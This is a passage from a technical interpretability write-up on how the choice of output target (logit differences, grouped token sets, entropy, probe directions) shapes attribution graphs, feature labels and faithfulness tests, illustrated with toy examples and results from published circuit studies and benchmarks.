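where Var_p(a) is the variance of the a_w, with each token weighted by its probability p_w, and the average runs over a large sample of text. This estimates the KL divergence caused by removing the weight. Adding the same amount to every logit gives a variance of zero, so effectiveness ignores a uniform shift. For a weight that affects one token only, the variance is a²p(1 − p). Raising a logit by 1 therefore scores 0.125 if the token has a probability of one half, and 0.0000005 if it has a probability of one in a million.

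By this measure, the weight from "IN" to "utions" is about a thousand times less effective than the best weights from the same token, and "E" rises to second place. Removing the least effective 70% of weights in the model hardly affected its predictions. For a feature that responds to the ends of French and other European words, though, the measure moved some irrelevant Arabic tokens down the ranking but left other harmful weights near the top. The model is tiny, with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, so the proportions may be different in a large one.

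Attribution graphs avoid much of this problem between features, because a feature that is inactive on the prompt has no node. Olah and colleagues give this as their main reason for studying such graphs. But every token has a logit on every prompt, so the analyst has to leave out tokens such as "duty". If "duty" had an output node, the "say 15" feature would have a positive edge to it.

### Where to set the lower limit

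The obvious rule leaves out any token whose probability on the prompt is below some minimum. Like the 95% rule, it can drop informative tokens when the model is confident. Haiku gets all 10,000 sums right. If it is nearly certain of 95, a strict minimum would remove 85, 94 and 96, the tokens that distinguish "sum ends in 5" from "sum near 92".

A better test is whether the token could become likely under some relevant change. At first, 98 and 91 were presumably improbable answers to 36 + 59, but each became the model's answer after an intervention that suppressed one digit. 85 would be a strong candidate on a similar prompt such as "calc: 26+59=", where some of the same features should be active. A comparable change is unlikely to make "duty" the answer to a sum.

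The limit also depends on which property the label describes. The tokens that the "discussing basketball" feature promotes most include "Lithuania" and "Lithuanian", presumably because basketball is popular in Lithuania. Neither could follow "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", so neither belongs among the outputs of that graph. But both are plausible in other texts about basketball, and they support the feature's general label. Similarly, one of Haiku's features promotes numbers that start with 95 and, less strongly, numbers that end with 95. Its effect on 951 shows what kind of feature it is, even though two numbers below 100 can't add up to 951.

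An analyst can use a wide list of tokens to name the feature and a short one to describe its role in the prompt at hand. The wide list should include tokens that are plausible in at least one context where the feature is active. The short list should include the likely tokens, plus a few that would become likely if the model lost one part of the calculation.

### Labels written by machines

Few people can inspect thousands of features by hand, so language models write most of the labels, usually from example texts in which the feature is active. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) indicates, in a comparison with its own descriptions, that some Neuronpedia labels also draw on the tokens the feature promotes most. These tokens add information about the feature's output, but some of them are accidental. When one short phrase combines both kinds of evidence, readers also can't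 tell whether it describes what the feature responds to or what it promotes.

Liu and colleagues give the example of a Gemma-2 2B feature whose Neuronpedia label, "Currency and exchange rates", is based only on example texts. When they amplified the feature, it promoted tokens such as "Somalia", "Iraqi" and "Mexican". The label would do little to explain why the feature appeared in a graph ending in the name of a country.

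Their own system, an AI agent named DAFI, writes three descriptions for each feature: what activates it, what it promotes, and how the two are related. It studies features from sparse autoencoders, which are similar to transcoders but reconstruct the model's activations at one point instead of predicting an MLP's output. To find what a feature promotes, the agent amplifies it in texts where it is already active and records which logits rise and fall. Unlike a fixed list of promoted tokens, these changes include the feature's effects through later layers.

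Each description has its own test:

- For the input, a language model writes texts that should activate the feature and similar texts that should not. The score is the harmonic mean of the two success rates, so a description has to do well on both.
- For the output, a language model judges which tokens fit the description. The score is the share of the total rise in logits that the description covers, minus a penalty for tokens that fit it but actually fell.
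- For the relation between them, a language model gives a rating from 1 to 5.

Suppose amplifying a feature raises the logit of "cute" by 3, "lovely" by 2 and an unrelated token by 1, and lowers "fierce" by 1. The description "affectionate words" covers 5 of the 6 points of increase, so it scores 5/6, or 0.83. "Adjectives for animals" covers the same 5 points but loses 1 because it also fits "fierce", so it scores 4/6, or 0.67. The score weights tokens by the change in their logits rather than their probability, so a token like "duty" could still lower the score of a good description.

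On 100 features, DAFI's output descriptions scored 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for Token Change, a method from *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025). DAFI's input descriptions scored 91.4%, compared with 78.3% for another agent. DAFI had an advantage in these comparisons because it can revise a description up to ten times in response to the same scores.

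DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the descriptions and also did the main scoring. As a check, Liu and colleagues rescored them with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose pass-or-fail decisions matched DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 87.1% of the time for outputs and 80.4% of the time for relations. Two researchers rated the relations for 40 features, and their ratings correlated with the automatic ones at about 0.8. People did not rate the output descriptions in this way, so the evidence for those comes from the two language models.

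For 215 features, both the input and output descriptions passed. Only 29.3% of these promoted the same concept they responded to. In 63.7%, the two concepts were different but related. For example, one feature responds to tourism and promotes the names of destinations. In the remaining 7%, the researchers found no connection. One such feature responds to "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst". These percentages depend on what counts as the same concept, which a language model judged and the researchers reviewed. Still, if roughly two-thirds of features promote something other than what they respond to, a label based only on example texts will often be wrong about a feature's effect on the output.

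### Checking a label with new prompts

Probe prompting, a technique from an informal 2025 project, tests feature labels by changing the prompt. It starts with an attribution graph for a sentence such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is Austin". A language model lists the concepts involved, such as Dallas, Texas and capital, and writes a short prompt about each one. A program then records where each feature is most active in each prompt. A feature that peaks on "Dallas" in nearly every prompt that mentions it gets the label "Dallas". A feature that peaks on "Dallas", "is" and "city" in different prompts probably responds to something else.

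Testing a feature on other prompts can correct a poor label. One feature in the Dallas graph had the automatic label "AssemblyCulture", but the probe prompts suggested it was related to Texas, and its strongest example was a Texas government document. The project also swapped the city in the prompt for another one, and about 64% of the features carried over. The share was 80–92% in early layers but at most half in late layers. Late features are the most likely to have names of the form "say X", and because fewer of them carry over, their labels have had the least testing across prompts.

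A more basic problem is that the method assigns "say X" labels without measuring whether the feature raises the logit of X. It assigns one when a feature in layer 7 or later peaks mostly on words like "is", and it takes X from the nearest meaningful word in the text. Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled "_6 + _9" in much the same way, by looking at what came next in the text. The project reports no interventions, and its replacement and completeness scores cannot test the labels because they depend on which features are in the graph, not on how those features are labelled.

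A stronger check would vary the prompt and measure the effect on several candidate tokens. The prompt "calc: 38+57=" has the same answer as 36 + 59, so the same candidates would be useful. But its numbers end in 8 and 7, so a "_6 + _9" feature should be inactive. A "sum ends in 5" feature should be active, and it should raise 85 as well as 95.

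## Targets wider than one token

Many questions about a model's output concern a group of tokens. A tokenizer may have one token for "Austin" with a space in front and another without, and both are correct. A word may have two spellings or an equally good synonym. If a sentence says a war began in 1732, any later year is a possible end date. Someone studying refusals wants to know why the model refused, whichever word the refusal started with.

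When a model can express a behaviour with either of two spellings, a graph for one spelling's token explains only part of that behaviour. Switching to that token's log-odds can make the explanation worse, because raising the other spelling's probability lowers those log-odds, so a feature that raises both spellings gets less credit.

### Comparing two groups

Let Y be the group of tokens that count as the behaviour, and N the group that count as the alternative, with no token in both. P(Y) is the total probability of the tokens in Y. The set target is

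log P(Y) − log P(N) = log Σ_{y∈Y} exp(z_y) − log Σ_{n∈N} exp(z_n)

The softmax denominator cancels, so tokens outside both groups don't affect the target. To get a direction for the output node, take the gradient of each term. For Y it is

∇ log Σ_{y∈Y} exp(u_y · x) = Σ_{y∈Y} exp(z_y) u_y / Σ_{y∈Y} exp(z_y) = Σ_{y∈Y} r_y u_y

where r_y = p_y / P(Y) is the token's share of the probability in its group. With s_n = p_n / P(N) for the other group, the whole gradient is

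Σ_{y∈Y} r_y u_y − Σ_{n∈N} s_n u_n

This is the probability-weighted mean unembedding vector of Y minus that of N. The weights in each group add up to 1, so adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the target. If each group has one token, the target is the ordinary logit difference. If Y has one token and N has all the others, the target is that token's log-odds.

A simpler option is the plain mean of the logits in Y minus the plain mean in N. It is linear, so it needs no approximation and its direction is the same on every prompt. But a variant the model would almost never write counts as much as the usual one.

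### Two spellings of one answer

Suppose a model continues "An elephant's skin is" with "gray" at 54% probability, "grey" at 6% and "brown" at 30%. These numbers and the features below are invented. Y contains both spellings of "gray", and N contains "brown".

The set target is log(0.60 / 0.30), or 0.69, which means the model is twice as likely to give the gray answer as the brown one. The logit of "gray" is 0.59 above that of "brown", and the logit of "grey" is 1.61 below it. The plain mean of these two differences is −0.51, and its negative sign wrongly suggests that the model prefers "brown".

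The shares within Y are 0.9 and 0.1, so a feature's credit is 0.9 times its effect on "gray", plus 0.1 times its effect on "grey", minus its effect on "brown".

| Feature | gray | grey | brown | Credit, set target | Credit, plain mean | Fall in set target if removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "say gray", either spelling | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| "not brown" | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "British spelling" | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.09 |
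| "American spelling" | 0.1 | −0.9 | 0 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.06 |

The plain mean gives "British spelling" as much credit as "not brown", although removing the British feature would change the target less than a tenth as much. It also counts "American spelling" as evidence against the gray answer, although that feature mostly moves probability from one spelling to the other. The set target scores both spelling features roughly correctly, but it is still a linear approximation, so it overstates the effect of removing "British spelling" completely.

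The shares r_y and s_n depend on the prompt, so the analyst has to recalculate the direction for each prompt. An unweighted mean may be good enough when the variants are about equally likely, or when the analyst wants one fixed direction for a whole set of prompts.

### Any later year

Circuits researchers used a target that sums over many tokens before attribution graphs existed. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave GPT-2 Small prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". (Hanna is also the first author of the circuit-tracer paper.) Writing YY for the last two digits of the start year, they measured

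Σ_{y>YY} p_y − Σ_{y≤YY} p_y

which is the probability of the later years minus the probability of the others. Over 10,000 prompts it averaged 81.7%.

This is a difference of probabilities, whereas the set target is a difference of their logarithms. If Y and N together hold all the probability, the gradient of P(Y) − P(N) works out as

2 P(Y) P(N) (Σ_{y∈Y} r_y u_y − Σ_{n∈N} s_n u_n)

The direction is the same, but the length shrinks as the model becomes more certain. At a difference of 81.7%, P(Y) would be about 0.91 and the factor about 0.17. When other tokens also have some probability, the two directions differ, because the probability difference also depends on those tokens.

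Hanna and colleagues measured the importance of each part of the model without using gradients. They replaced the input to one part at a time with its input from a prompt whose start year ended in 01, and recorded how much the probability difference fell. The most important parts were the last four MLPs and some attention heads that bring the start year to the final position. When they kept the original input for this circuit and gave the rest of the model the 01 input, the difference was 72.7%, or 89.5% of its normal value. When they did the reverse, it fell to −36.6%.

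The four MLPs have different roles even though they share a target. The first works mostly through the later ones. Replacing its direct contribution to the logits lowered performance by 14%, and replacing its indirect contribution by 39%. The third works mostly directly, with drops of 56% for the direct contribution and 16% for the indirect. The last favours roughly the first 50 years after the start year, which limits how long the event can last. No single neuron in the third MLP computes "greater than", but its ten most important neurons together compute a rough version of it.

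A target that sums over many tokens can also give the wrong behaviour a high score. A model that always answered "99" would score a perfect 1 on the probability difference without using the start year. Hanna and colleagues therefore added a narrower measure, the probability of the year just after YY minus that of the year just before it. GPT-2 averaged 6.0% on this measure, so its predictions depend on the start year.

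They also had to check which tokens belonged in the groups. GPT-2's tokenizer turns "1700" into one token, so in ordinary text "00" never follows "17" as a separate token. They left out every year that the tokenizer keeps whole. Anyone who lists the variants of an answer needs to make the same check, or the group may contain tokens that never occur in that position in ordinary text.

How the analyst defines the group matters too. On prompts that say a war "ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", GPT-2 uses the same circuit and still predicts later years, although the correct years are earlier. The circuit therefore supports the group on both kinds of prompt if the analyst defines it as the later years, but opposes it on these prompts if the analyst defines it as the correct years.

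### Different reasons for different years

A group can also combine tokens that the model promotes for different reasons. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, revisits the same task with a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 Small. For the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the researchers ranked features separately for each of the ten most likely tokens and kept the top 16 for each.

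Some of these features favour later years, but over different ranges. One mostly promotes years above 60. Another is active only for start years from 6 to 14 and promotes end years from about 10 to 30. Others have no obvious connection to "greater than". One, which ranked 6th of 146 features for the token "20", responds to odd start years and promotes even end years. Another promotes multiples of 5, and another promotes numbers ending in 2, mostly after start years ending in 1.

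Goodfire did not use a set target, but the effect of one on these features is fairly easy to predict. Let Y be the years after 11 and N the years up to 11. The feature for even numbers raises even years and lowers odd years in both groups, so much of its credit would cancel. This is appropriate for explaining why GPT-2 chose a later year, but not why it chose 1720. The features for years above 60 and for years from 10 to 30 could both have positive edges, and the graph would not show that they support different answers.

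As with a logit difference, the solution is to report the separate effects too, in this case on a few individual years. In the elephant example, the separate effects would show that "British spelling" acts on only one spelling.

The evidence for these roles is limited. The features were selected on one prompt, and the two kinds of evidence, each feature's effect on the logits and its example texts, sometimes disagree. The example texts for the feature that promotes years above 60 suggest that it tracks the largest year in a sequence, but its effect on the logits barely depends on the start year.

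### Custom targets in circuit-tracer

The November 2025 circuit-tracer paper by Hanna and colleagues already mentions custom targets, but the library's release notes give a later date for some of them. Hanna and colleagues say that before version 0.4.0, released in February 2026, users could start only from the most likely tokens. A graph made with an earlier release therefore probably has the default output nodes, unless its author modified the code.

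Since that version, users can supply either of two things:

- a list of tokens, as text or as token numbers, however unlikely they are;
- any vector with as many entries as the residual stream, for which the release notes give the difference between two unembedding vectors as an example.

A list of tokens produces a separate output node for each token, even if they are all variants of one answer. To make a set target, the analyst first combines the tokens' unembedding vectors into one. In the elephant example, the combined vector is 0.9 times the vector for "gray", plus 0.1 times the vector for "grey", minus the vector for "brown".

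Other smooth functions of the logits work in the same way, through their gradients at the point the model reached. One example is the entropy of the whole distribution, H = −Σ_w p_w log p_w, which measures how unsure the model is. Its gradient is

−Σ_w p_w (log p_w + H) u_w

The weight is negative for tokens with a probability above exp(−H) and positive for the rest. A feature gets credit for raising unlikely tokens or lowering likely ones, so a graph with this target would show what made the model's prediction less certain. *Custom Attribution Targets for Contrastive Attribution*, a tutorial for the older attribution library Inseq, lists entropy and probability among the built-in scores and explains how to add others.

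### Directions that are not tokens

The vector can also be the direction v of a concept detector, as in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* A feature that writes d to the final residual stream gets credit v · d. This helps when no list of tokens captures the behaviour, as with a tone of voice.

The direction v may not correspond to anything the model would write. If v has the same dot product with the unembedding vector of every plausible token, a feature that writes along v acts like the "any word" feature and changes no prediction, but it still gets full credit for the target.

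An analyst can check for this by calculating u_w · v for every token w and taking the probability-weighted variance of these values, as in the measure for interference weights. If the variance is close to zero, moving along v hardly changes the prediction. If it is large, the plausible tokens with the highest and lowest values show what the direction promotes in this context.

A direction can also change the prediction and still have the wrong label. For example, a detector trained to separate harmful requests from harmless ones may respond to the topic of the request, so its score could be high even when the model complies. The graph would then explain how the model recognises the topic instead of why it refuses.

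### Answers longer than one token

A refusal is usually a whole sentence, and its first word may not distinguish it from other answers. The refusal in the bomb example begins with "I", but so does "I can help with that". A graph for this token may therefore explain why the answer is in the first person without explaining why it is a refusal.

One solution is to add "I" to the prompt and trace from the next token. Y could then contain words that start a refusal, such as "cannot" and "won't", and N could contain "can" and "will". If the tokenizer splits "can't" after "can", "can" begins both a refusal and an offer of help, and the analyst has to go one token further to separate them.

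The probability of a whole answer suggests a more ambitious target. For an answer y₁, y₂, …, y_T it is

log P(answer) = Σ_t log p(y_t | prompt, y₁, …, y_{t−1})

Each term belongs to a different position, so a graph for this target needs an output node at each position. Each term's gradient includes the factor 1 − p, so the tokens the model was sure of would barely count. Suppose Gemma-2 2B answered the Dallas question with "Fort Worth". "Fort" has a probability of 3.6%, which gives a factor of 0.96. If "Worth" then had a probability of 99%, its factor would be 0.01, and the graph would be almost entirely about "Fort".

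Using log-odds at each position would give the two tokens similar weight. But when the model predicts "Worth", "Fort" is already part of its input, so the graph would probably trace "Worth" back to "Fort". That attribution is correct, but it doesn't explain why the model chose Fort Worth.

Comparing two whole answers is harder. The model's computation is the same for both until they first differ. After that, the model processes different text, with different activations and attention patterns, so one attribution graph can't contain both continuations. It can contain the point where the answers diverge, and a set target there can compare all the acceptable next tokens with all the unacceptable ones.

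Existing tools mostly work one token at a time. Hanna and colleagues say their circuits explain behaviours that can be expressed as a single next-token prediction. Inseq's targets are called step scores because each applies to one step of the generated text. Tan and colleagues start from failures of whole responses, but they contrast a single pair of tokens in each response.

A model may settle on its answer before the first point of difference. For example, a model that makes an arithmetic error early in a long solution may write the wrong final digit with complete confidence. A graph for that digit would lead back to the line containing the error, which is now part of the text. To explain the error itself, the analyst would need a second graph that targets the token where it occurred.

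## Testing whether the explanation is faithful

An attribution graph can describe the model incorrectly, or describe it correctly but explain something other than what the analyst asked about. An experiment that detects one of these failures can easily miss the other.

A graph is unfaithful when it shows a mechanism that the model does not use, which can happen even if the transcoder predicts every MLP output correctly. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, repeats a warning from the researcher Chris Olah that a transcoder may reach the right outputs by some other route, in which case its explanation may fail on unfamiliar text. Ameisen and colleagues give a possible example. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produce a graph in which Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then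 keep reinforcing each other. The cross-layer transcoder collapses the repeated Copenhagen features into layer 1, and its graph does not show the reinforcement. That graph is easier to read, but it is unfaithful if the model does build up its answer by reinforcement.

The other failure can happen even if the transcoder has no flaws. In the invented Michael Jordan example, a graph for the raw basketball logit correctly attributes nothing to K, because the logit is 6 with or without K. The graph would still mislead someone who wanted to know why the model did not choose football, and no experiment on the basketball logit could reveal the problem.

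The choice of output nodes mainly affects this second kind of failure. The features and the edges between them are the same for every target, so any mistakes in them are too. The target can only change how much those mistakes matter, by giving more or less weight to the parts of the computation that the transcoder explains badly.

### Removing features from the invented example

The invented example specifies every feature's direct contribution exactly, so removing the features one at a time tests the attributions cleanly. The table shows what is left after each removal, with normalisation held fixed.

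| Feature removed | P(basketball) | Basketball logit | Log-odds | basketball − football | basketball − "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.976 | 6 | 3.69 | 4 | 5 |
| S, "say a sport" | 0.867 | 3 | 1.87 | 4 | 2 |
| J, "Michael Jordan" | 0.844 | 4 | 1.69 | 2 | 3 |
| K, "not football" | 0.876 | 6 | 1.95 | 2 | 5 |
| G, "any word" | 0.976 | 5 | 3.69 | 4 | 5 |

The columns give different accounts of what matters. S has the largest effect on the raw logit, and K has none. Only J and K affect the difference between basketball and football. S, J and K affect the probability about equally.

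Suppose an analyst builds a graph for basketball minus football and tests it by measuring the probability of "basketball". The graph gives S zero credit, yet removing S lowers the probability further than removing K does. The analyst might conclude that the graph is wrong, although it predicts the logit difference perfectly. The metric in the test has to match the target of the graph. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) builds this requirement into its definition of faithfulness. A task there consists of a dataset and a score function s, and one measure of how far a circuit C departs from the model M is the average of

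|s(M(x), y) − s(C(x), y)|

over the inputs x and answers y in the dataset. Changing s changes the result, even if the circuit and the model stay the same.

The log-odds column shows a different problem, caused by gradients being local. The linear credits were 2 for J, 1.46 for K and 0.81 for S, but removing each feature lowers the log-odds by 2.00, 1.74 and 1.81. Removing S therefore has slightly more effect than removing K, even though S has much less credit. S raises basketball and football equally, so it increases the log-odds only by making basketball more likely relative to "the", which starts with 27% of the remaining probability. As S is turned down, football becomes less likely, and "the" has 88% of the remainder once S is gone. A credit calculated at that point would be 2.64. Averaging the credit over five evenly spaced stages of the removal gives 1.815, very close to the actual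 fall of 1.814. Integrated gradients, a common correction to gradient-based attribution, is based on this idea.

The effects of single removals do not always add up to the effect of a joint removal, either. Removing both S and K lowers the log-odds by 2.38, but their separate effects sum to 3.55. Without S, "the" is the main competitor, and K does not lower that token's logit.

### Interventions on real graphs

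In a real model nobody knows the contributions in advance, so *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) treats an attribution graph as a hypothesis until an intervention has tested it. Its example comes from Anthropic's study of the Dallas question in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The graph contained a Texas feature on the path to "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that feature and added a California feature, the model answered "Sacramento".

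This is good evidence that the model works out the state before it names the capital. It does not explain why the model named the capital rather than the state, because the swap changed only the state and not the request for a capital. One could test that by suppressing the features for capitals and measuring the logit of "Austin" minus the logit of "Texas".

An intervention also needs a control, since suppressing any large group of features may disturb the output. For features that share a concept label, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) specifies a random control set with the same number of features in each layer, drawn from outside every labelled group. If suppressing the random set changes the target just as much, the experiment has not shown that the labelled concept matters.

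Ameisen and colleagues went beyond individual cases by running ablations on 20 prompts. Influence was the best predictor of KL divergence, and the influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. In their three published scatter plots, few pairs had a large influence but no effect, or a small influence but a large effect. Some mismatches may occur because features that were inactive at first become active and partly offset the ablation.

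That correlation uses absolute values, so a graph with the sign of every edge reversed would have scored the same. When two tokens compete, the sign of an edge matters as much as its size. If K's edge to football were +2 instead of −2, K would favour football.

Some agreement between the graph and the experiments is also almost guaranteed. Ameisen and colleagues keep attention patterns fixed in both, so the direct effect of one feature on the next is nearly the same calculation. Suppose that in the graph, feature A excites B, B excites C, and C raises a token's logit. Suppressing A will lower B almost automatically, so the informative result is whether C and the logit also fall.

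Experimenters can choose the strength of an intervention and the layers it covers. A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, and the researchers typically chose the range that gave the largest effect. They also often had to multiply a feature's activation by a negative factor rather than just set it to zero. In the acronym example, a factor of −1 on the "say _A" group had only a minor effect on the "DAG" logit, and a visible effect required a factor of −5. The researchers point out that this group contains one feature, while the "say D_" group contains six. Even so, an effect that appears only at a chosen strength and range of layers is weaker evidence than one predicted in advance, and they describe their validation as very coarse.

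They also tested the local replacement model as a whole by making the same change in it and in the original model, then comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised mean squared error of about 0.4. At a cosine of 0.8, even the best rescaling of the predicted effect would leave an error of 1 − 0.8², or 0.36, so most of the error at this stage is probably in the effect's direction, with little in its size. Over more layers, the direction gets gradually less accurate and the size much less accurate. They suspect that the size drifts because the replacement model does not recompute its normalisation denominators.

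Output nodes come after the last layer, so this drift affects early features most. Errors can build up over more layers after a Michael Jordan feature near the beginning of the model than after a "say basketball" feature near the end, so the graph's estimate of the Michael Jordan feature's total effect on the output is less reliable.

*DifFRACT* (2026) applied a similar test to FLUX.1 [schnell], an image generator. For 86 targets, it compared the influence of individual features in the unpruned graph with the effect of ablating them in the original model. It reports fidelity comparable to what Ameisen and colleagues found. The targets came from the paper's own case studies rather than a random sample, and the comparison again uses absolute values.

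### Why KL divergence cannot settle a question about two tokens

KL divergence combines the changes in all the tokens' probabilities into one number, so it doesn't identify which tokens changed. In the invented example, removing S gives the largest KL divergence of any feature, 0.098, but leaves the difference between basketball and football unchanged at 4. Removing K gives a smaller divergence, 0.072, but halves that difference.

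The KL divergence can also be small when two tokens reverse their order. Suppose two unlikely tokens have probabilities of 0.2% and 0.02%, and removing a feature swaps these probabilities. Their logit difference goes from +2.3 to −2.3, but the KL divergence is only about 0.004, less than a twentieth of the value for S, because both tokens have so little probability.

The result from the 20 prompts therefore supports using influence to identify the features that affect the prediction as a whole, roughly as it is used when pruning a default graph. The result does not show that a graph for basketball minus football finds the features that determine which of the two has the higher logit. Testing that claim requires ablating each feature and recording the size and sign of the change in the logit difference.

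### Metrics in earlier circuit research

Circuits researchers studied the effect of the metric before attribution graphs existed. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared several metrics for activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another. The model first processes a normal prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and then a corrupted one, such as "The Colosseum is in". In a third run, on the corrupted prompt, the researchers restore one component to its value from the normal prompt and measure how far the answer "Paris" recovers.

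On facts like this one, the choice of metric changed how much different token positions seemed to matter in GPT-2 XL. Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs at different positions and compared the total effect at the subject's last token with the total at its middle tokens. The last token had 4.33 times the effect of the middle tokens when measured by probability, but 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. When they corrupted the prompt with random noise instead of another landmark, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the last token had the larger effect by probability but the smaller effect by logit difference.

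Probability can also miss components that work against the correct answer. GPT-2 Small has two Negative Name Mover Heads, which make the correct name less likely in sentences about Mary and John. On the corrupted prompts, the correct name had an average probability of 3%, so restoring a negative head could not lower it by more than 3 percentage points. Restoring one head lowered it by 2.2 points, less than the detection threshold of about 2.7. Logit difference and KL divergence both detected both heads. With a stronger corruption that replaced all the names, the correct name's probability started at about 0.05%, and the probability metric detected neither head. Logit difference could still detect them.

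Zhang and Nanda recommend logit difference, partly because it cancels the effect of a head that raises the logit of every name. They consider KL divergence reasonable too, since it covers the whole output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends trying many metrics and gives the most weight to logit difference where they disagree. This advice suits a question about two tokens, but not one about how the model came to consider a sport at all.

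### What the removed part is replaced with

A test's result depends on the metric and also on what the researcher substitutes for an ablated activation. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found for the Mary and John task. In the original test, the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. When Miller and colleagues ablated the connections outside the circuit instead of whole components, the median recovery rose well above 100%, so the logit difference between the correct and incorrect names was larger in the circuit than in the full model. Scores fell when they took replacement activations from single prompts instead of an average, and when they ablated at every token position.

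The scores also depended on the order of the arithmetic. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first and then took the ratio. Averaging the ratios of individual prompts gave substantially higher scores. For example, if the model's logit differences on two prompts were 4 and 0.1 and the circuit's were 3 and 0.5, the ratio of the averages would be 85%, but the individual ratios would be 75% and 500%, which average 288%. In the real data, a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

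Zero ablation replaces an activation with zero, which deletes everything it carries, while mean ablation replaces it with an average over similar prompts, which deletes only what varies between them. Miller and colleagues conclude that zero ablation is right for a circuit that should include the decision to say a name, and mean ablation for one that takes that decision as given.

The value that replaces S's activation can also determine whether S seems important. Setting S to zero lowers the basketball logit from 6 to 3. Replacing S with its activation on the same sentence about a tennis player would probably change the logit very little, because that sentence should also be completed with a sport. S would then seem unimportant even if the metric were the raw logit. Zero fits an attribution graph naturally, because edge weights measure contributions relative to an activation of zero. Replacing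 S with its average activation over similar prompts tests a narrower claim about what distinguishes this prompt from the others.

### A benchmark with a fixed metric

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to make tests of this kind comparable. Its circuit track covers four tasks: the Mary and John task, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, plus a small model trained to contain a known circuit. Each method ranks the connections between attention heads and MLPs. The benchmark then keeps the top-ranked connections at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the total, and gives the rest their values from a counterfactual prompt. The faithfulness of a circuit C is

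f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where N is the full model, ∅ is the model with everything ablated, and m is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the counterfactual prompt's answer. A circuit that matches the full model has f = 1.

As Mueller and colleagues acknowledge, the choice of m defines the task. The invented example shows how much can depend on it. S and J are the two features with the most influence on the raw basketball logit, and J and K are the only ones with any influence on basketball minus football. Keeping one pair and setting the other features to zero gives these values of f:

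| Features kept | m = basketball − football | m = log-odds of basketball |
|---|---|---|
| J and K | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| S and J | 0.50 | 0.60 |

With the logit difference as the metric, J and K form a perfect circuit, while S and J recover half of the behaviour. With log-odds, S and J score slightly higher than J and K.

The benchmark summarises f over all circuit sizes in two ways. If k is the fraction of connections kept, the circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under f, ∫ f(C_k) dk, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between f and 1, ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk, and zero is best. If a circuit leaves out a negative head and reaches f = 1.25, the extra 0.25 improves its CPR but worsens its CMD. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition using this benchmark, suggests CPR for finding what makes a model do well and CMD for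 explaining its full algorithm, including undesirable behaviour. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out that CMD penalises methods that correctly give a negative component a large score, because they include it early, which lowers f and so raises CMD.

A form of attribution patching with integrated gradients, which averages gradients over five steps, did best on average. On the Mary and John task in GPT-2, it reached a CMD of 0.03, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. Ablating every connection separately, which measures each effect exactly, scored 0.02 on GPT-2 but 0.49 on Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples for this slow method, and that the effects of single ablations may not predict the effect of removing many connections together. S and K are a small example of this, since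 their joint effect was much smaller than the sum of their separate effects.

A low CMD does not show that small circuits are faithful. The integral gives equal weight to equal ranges of k, so circuits with at most a tenth of the connections account for only a tenth of the score. A method whose circuits explained nothing at 5% of the connections and everything from 10% upwards would still have a CMD of about 0.07. For comparison, a method whose circuits explained nothing until they included every connection would score 0.75, as random circuits did on GPT-2. This matters because people can read only very small circuits, and default pruning of an attribution graph keeps about one edge in 500.

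The benchmark offers some evidence that the method of finding a circuit should match the test. On GPT-2, plain attribution patching had a CMD of 0.03 when it found the circuit using counterfactual prompts, which the test also uses, and 0.29 when it used average activations. Mueller and colleagues expected this because the counterfactual version is designed to find the same distinction that the test measures. The same should hold for output targets, but the benchmark can't confirm it because m is always a logit difference.

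### Evaluations from 2026

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) tested its replacement models before building graphs from them. It covered four language models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and used 50 prompts per model for each stage of the memory process it studied. For the smallest model, the replacement's top token matched the original's 98.7% of the time. Ameisen and colleagues reported only 50% for 18L, but their test left out confident predictions, which are easier to match.

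Checking whether the top token matches is a weak test when the question is about competing tokens. A replacement model could keep "Austin" in first place while cutting its lead over "Texas" from 2.4 to 0.1. The paper also measures KL divergence over the 100 highest logits, which is more sensitive but does not identify which tokens changed. Both measures compare only outputs, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that matching behaviour cannot distinguish between mechanisms that behave alike.

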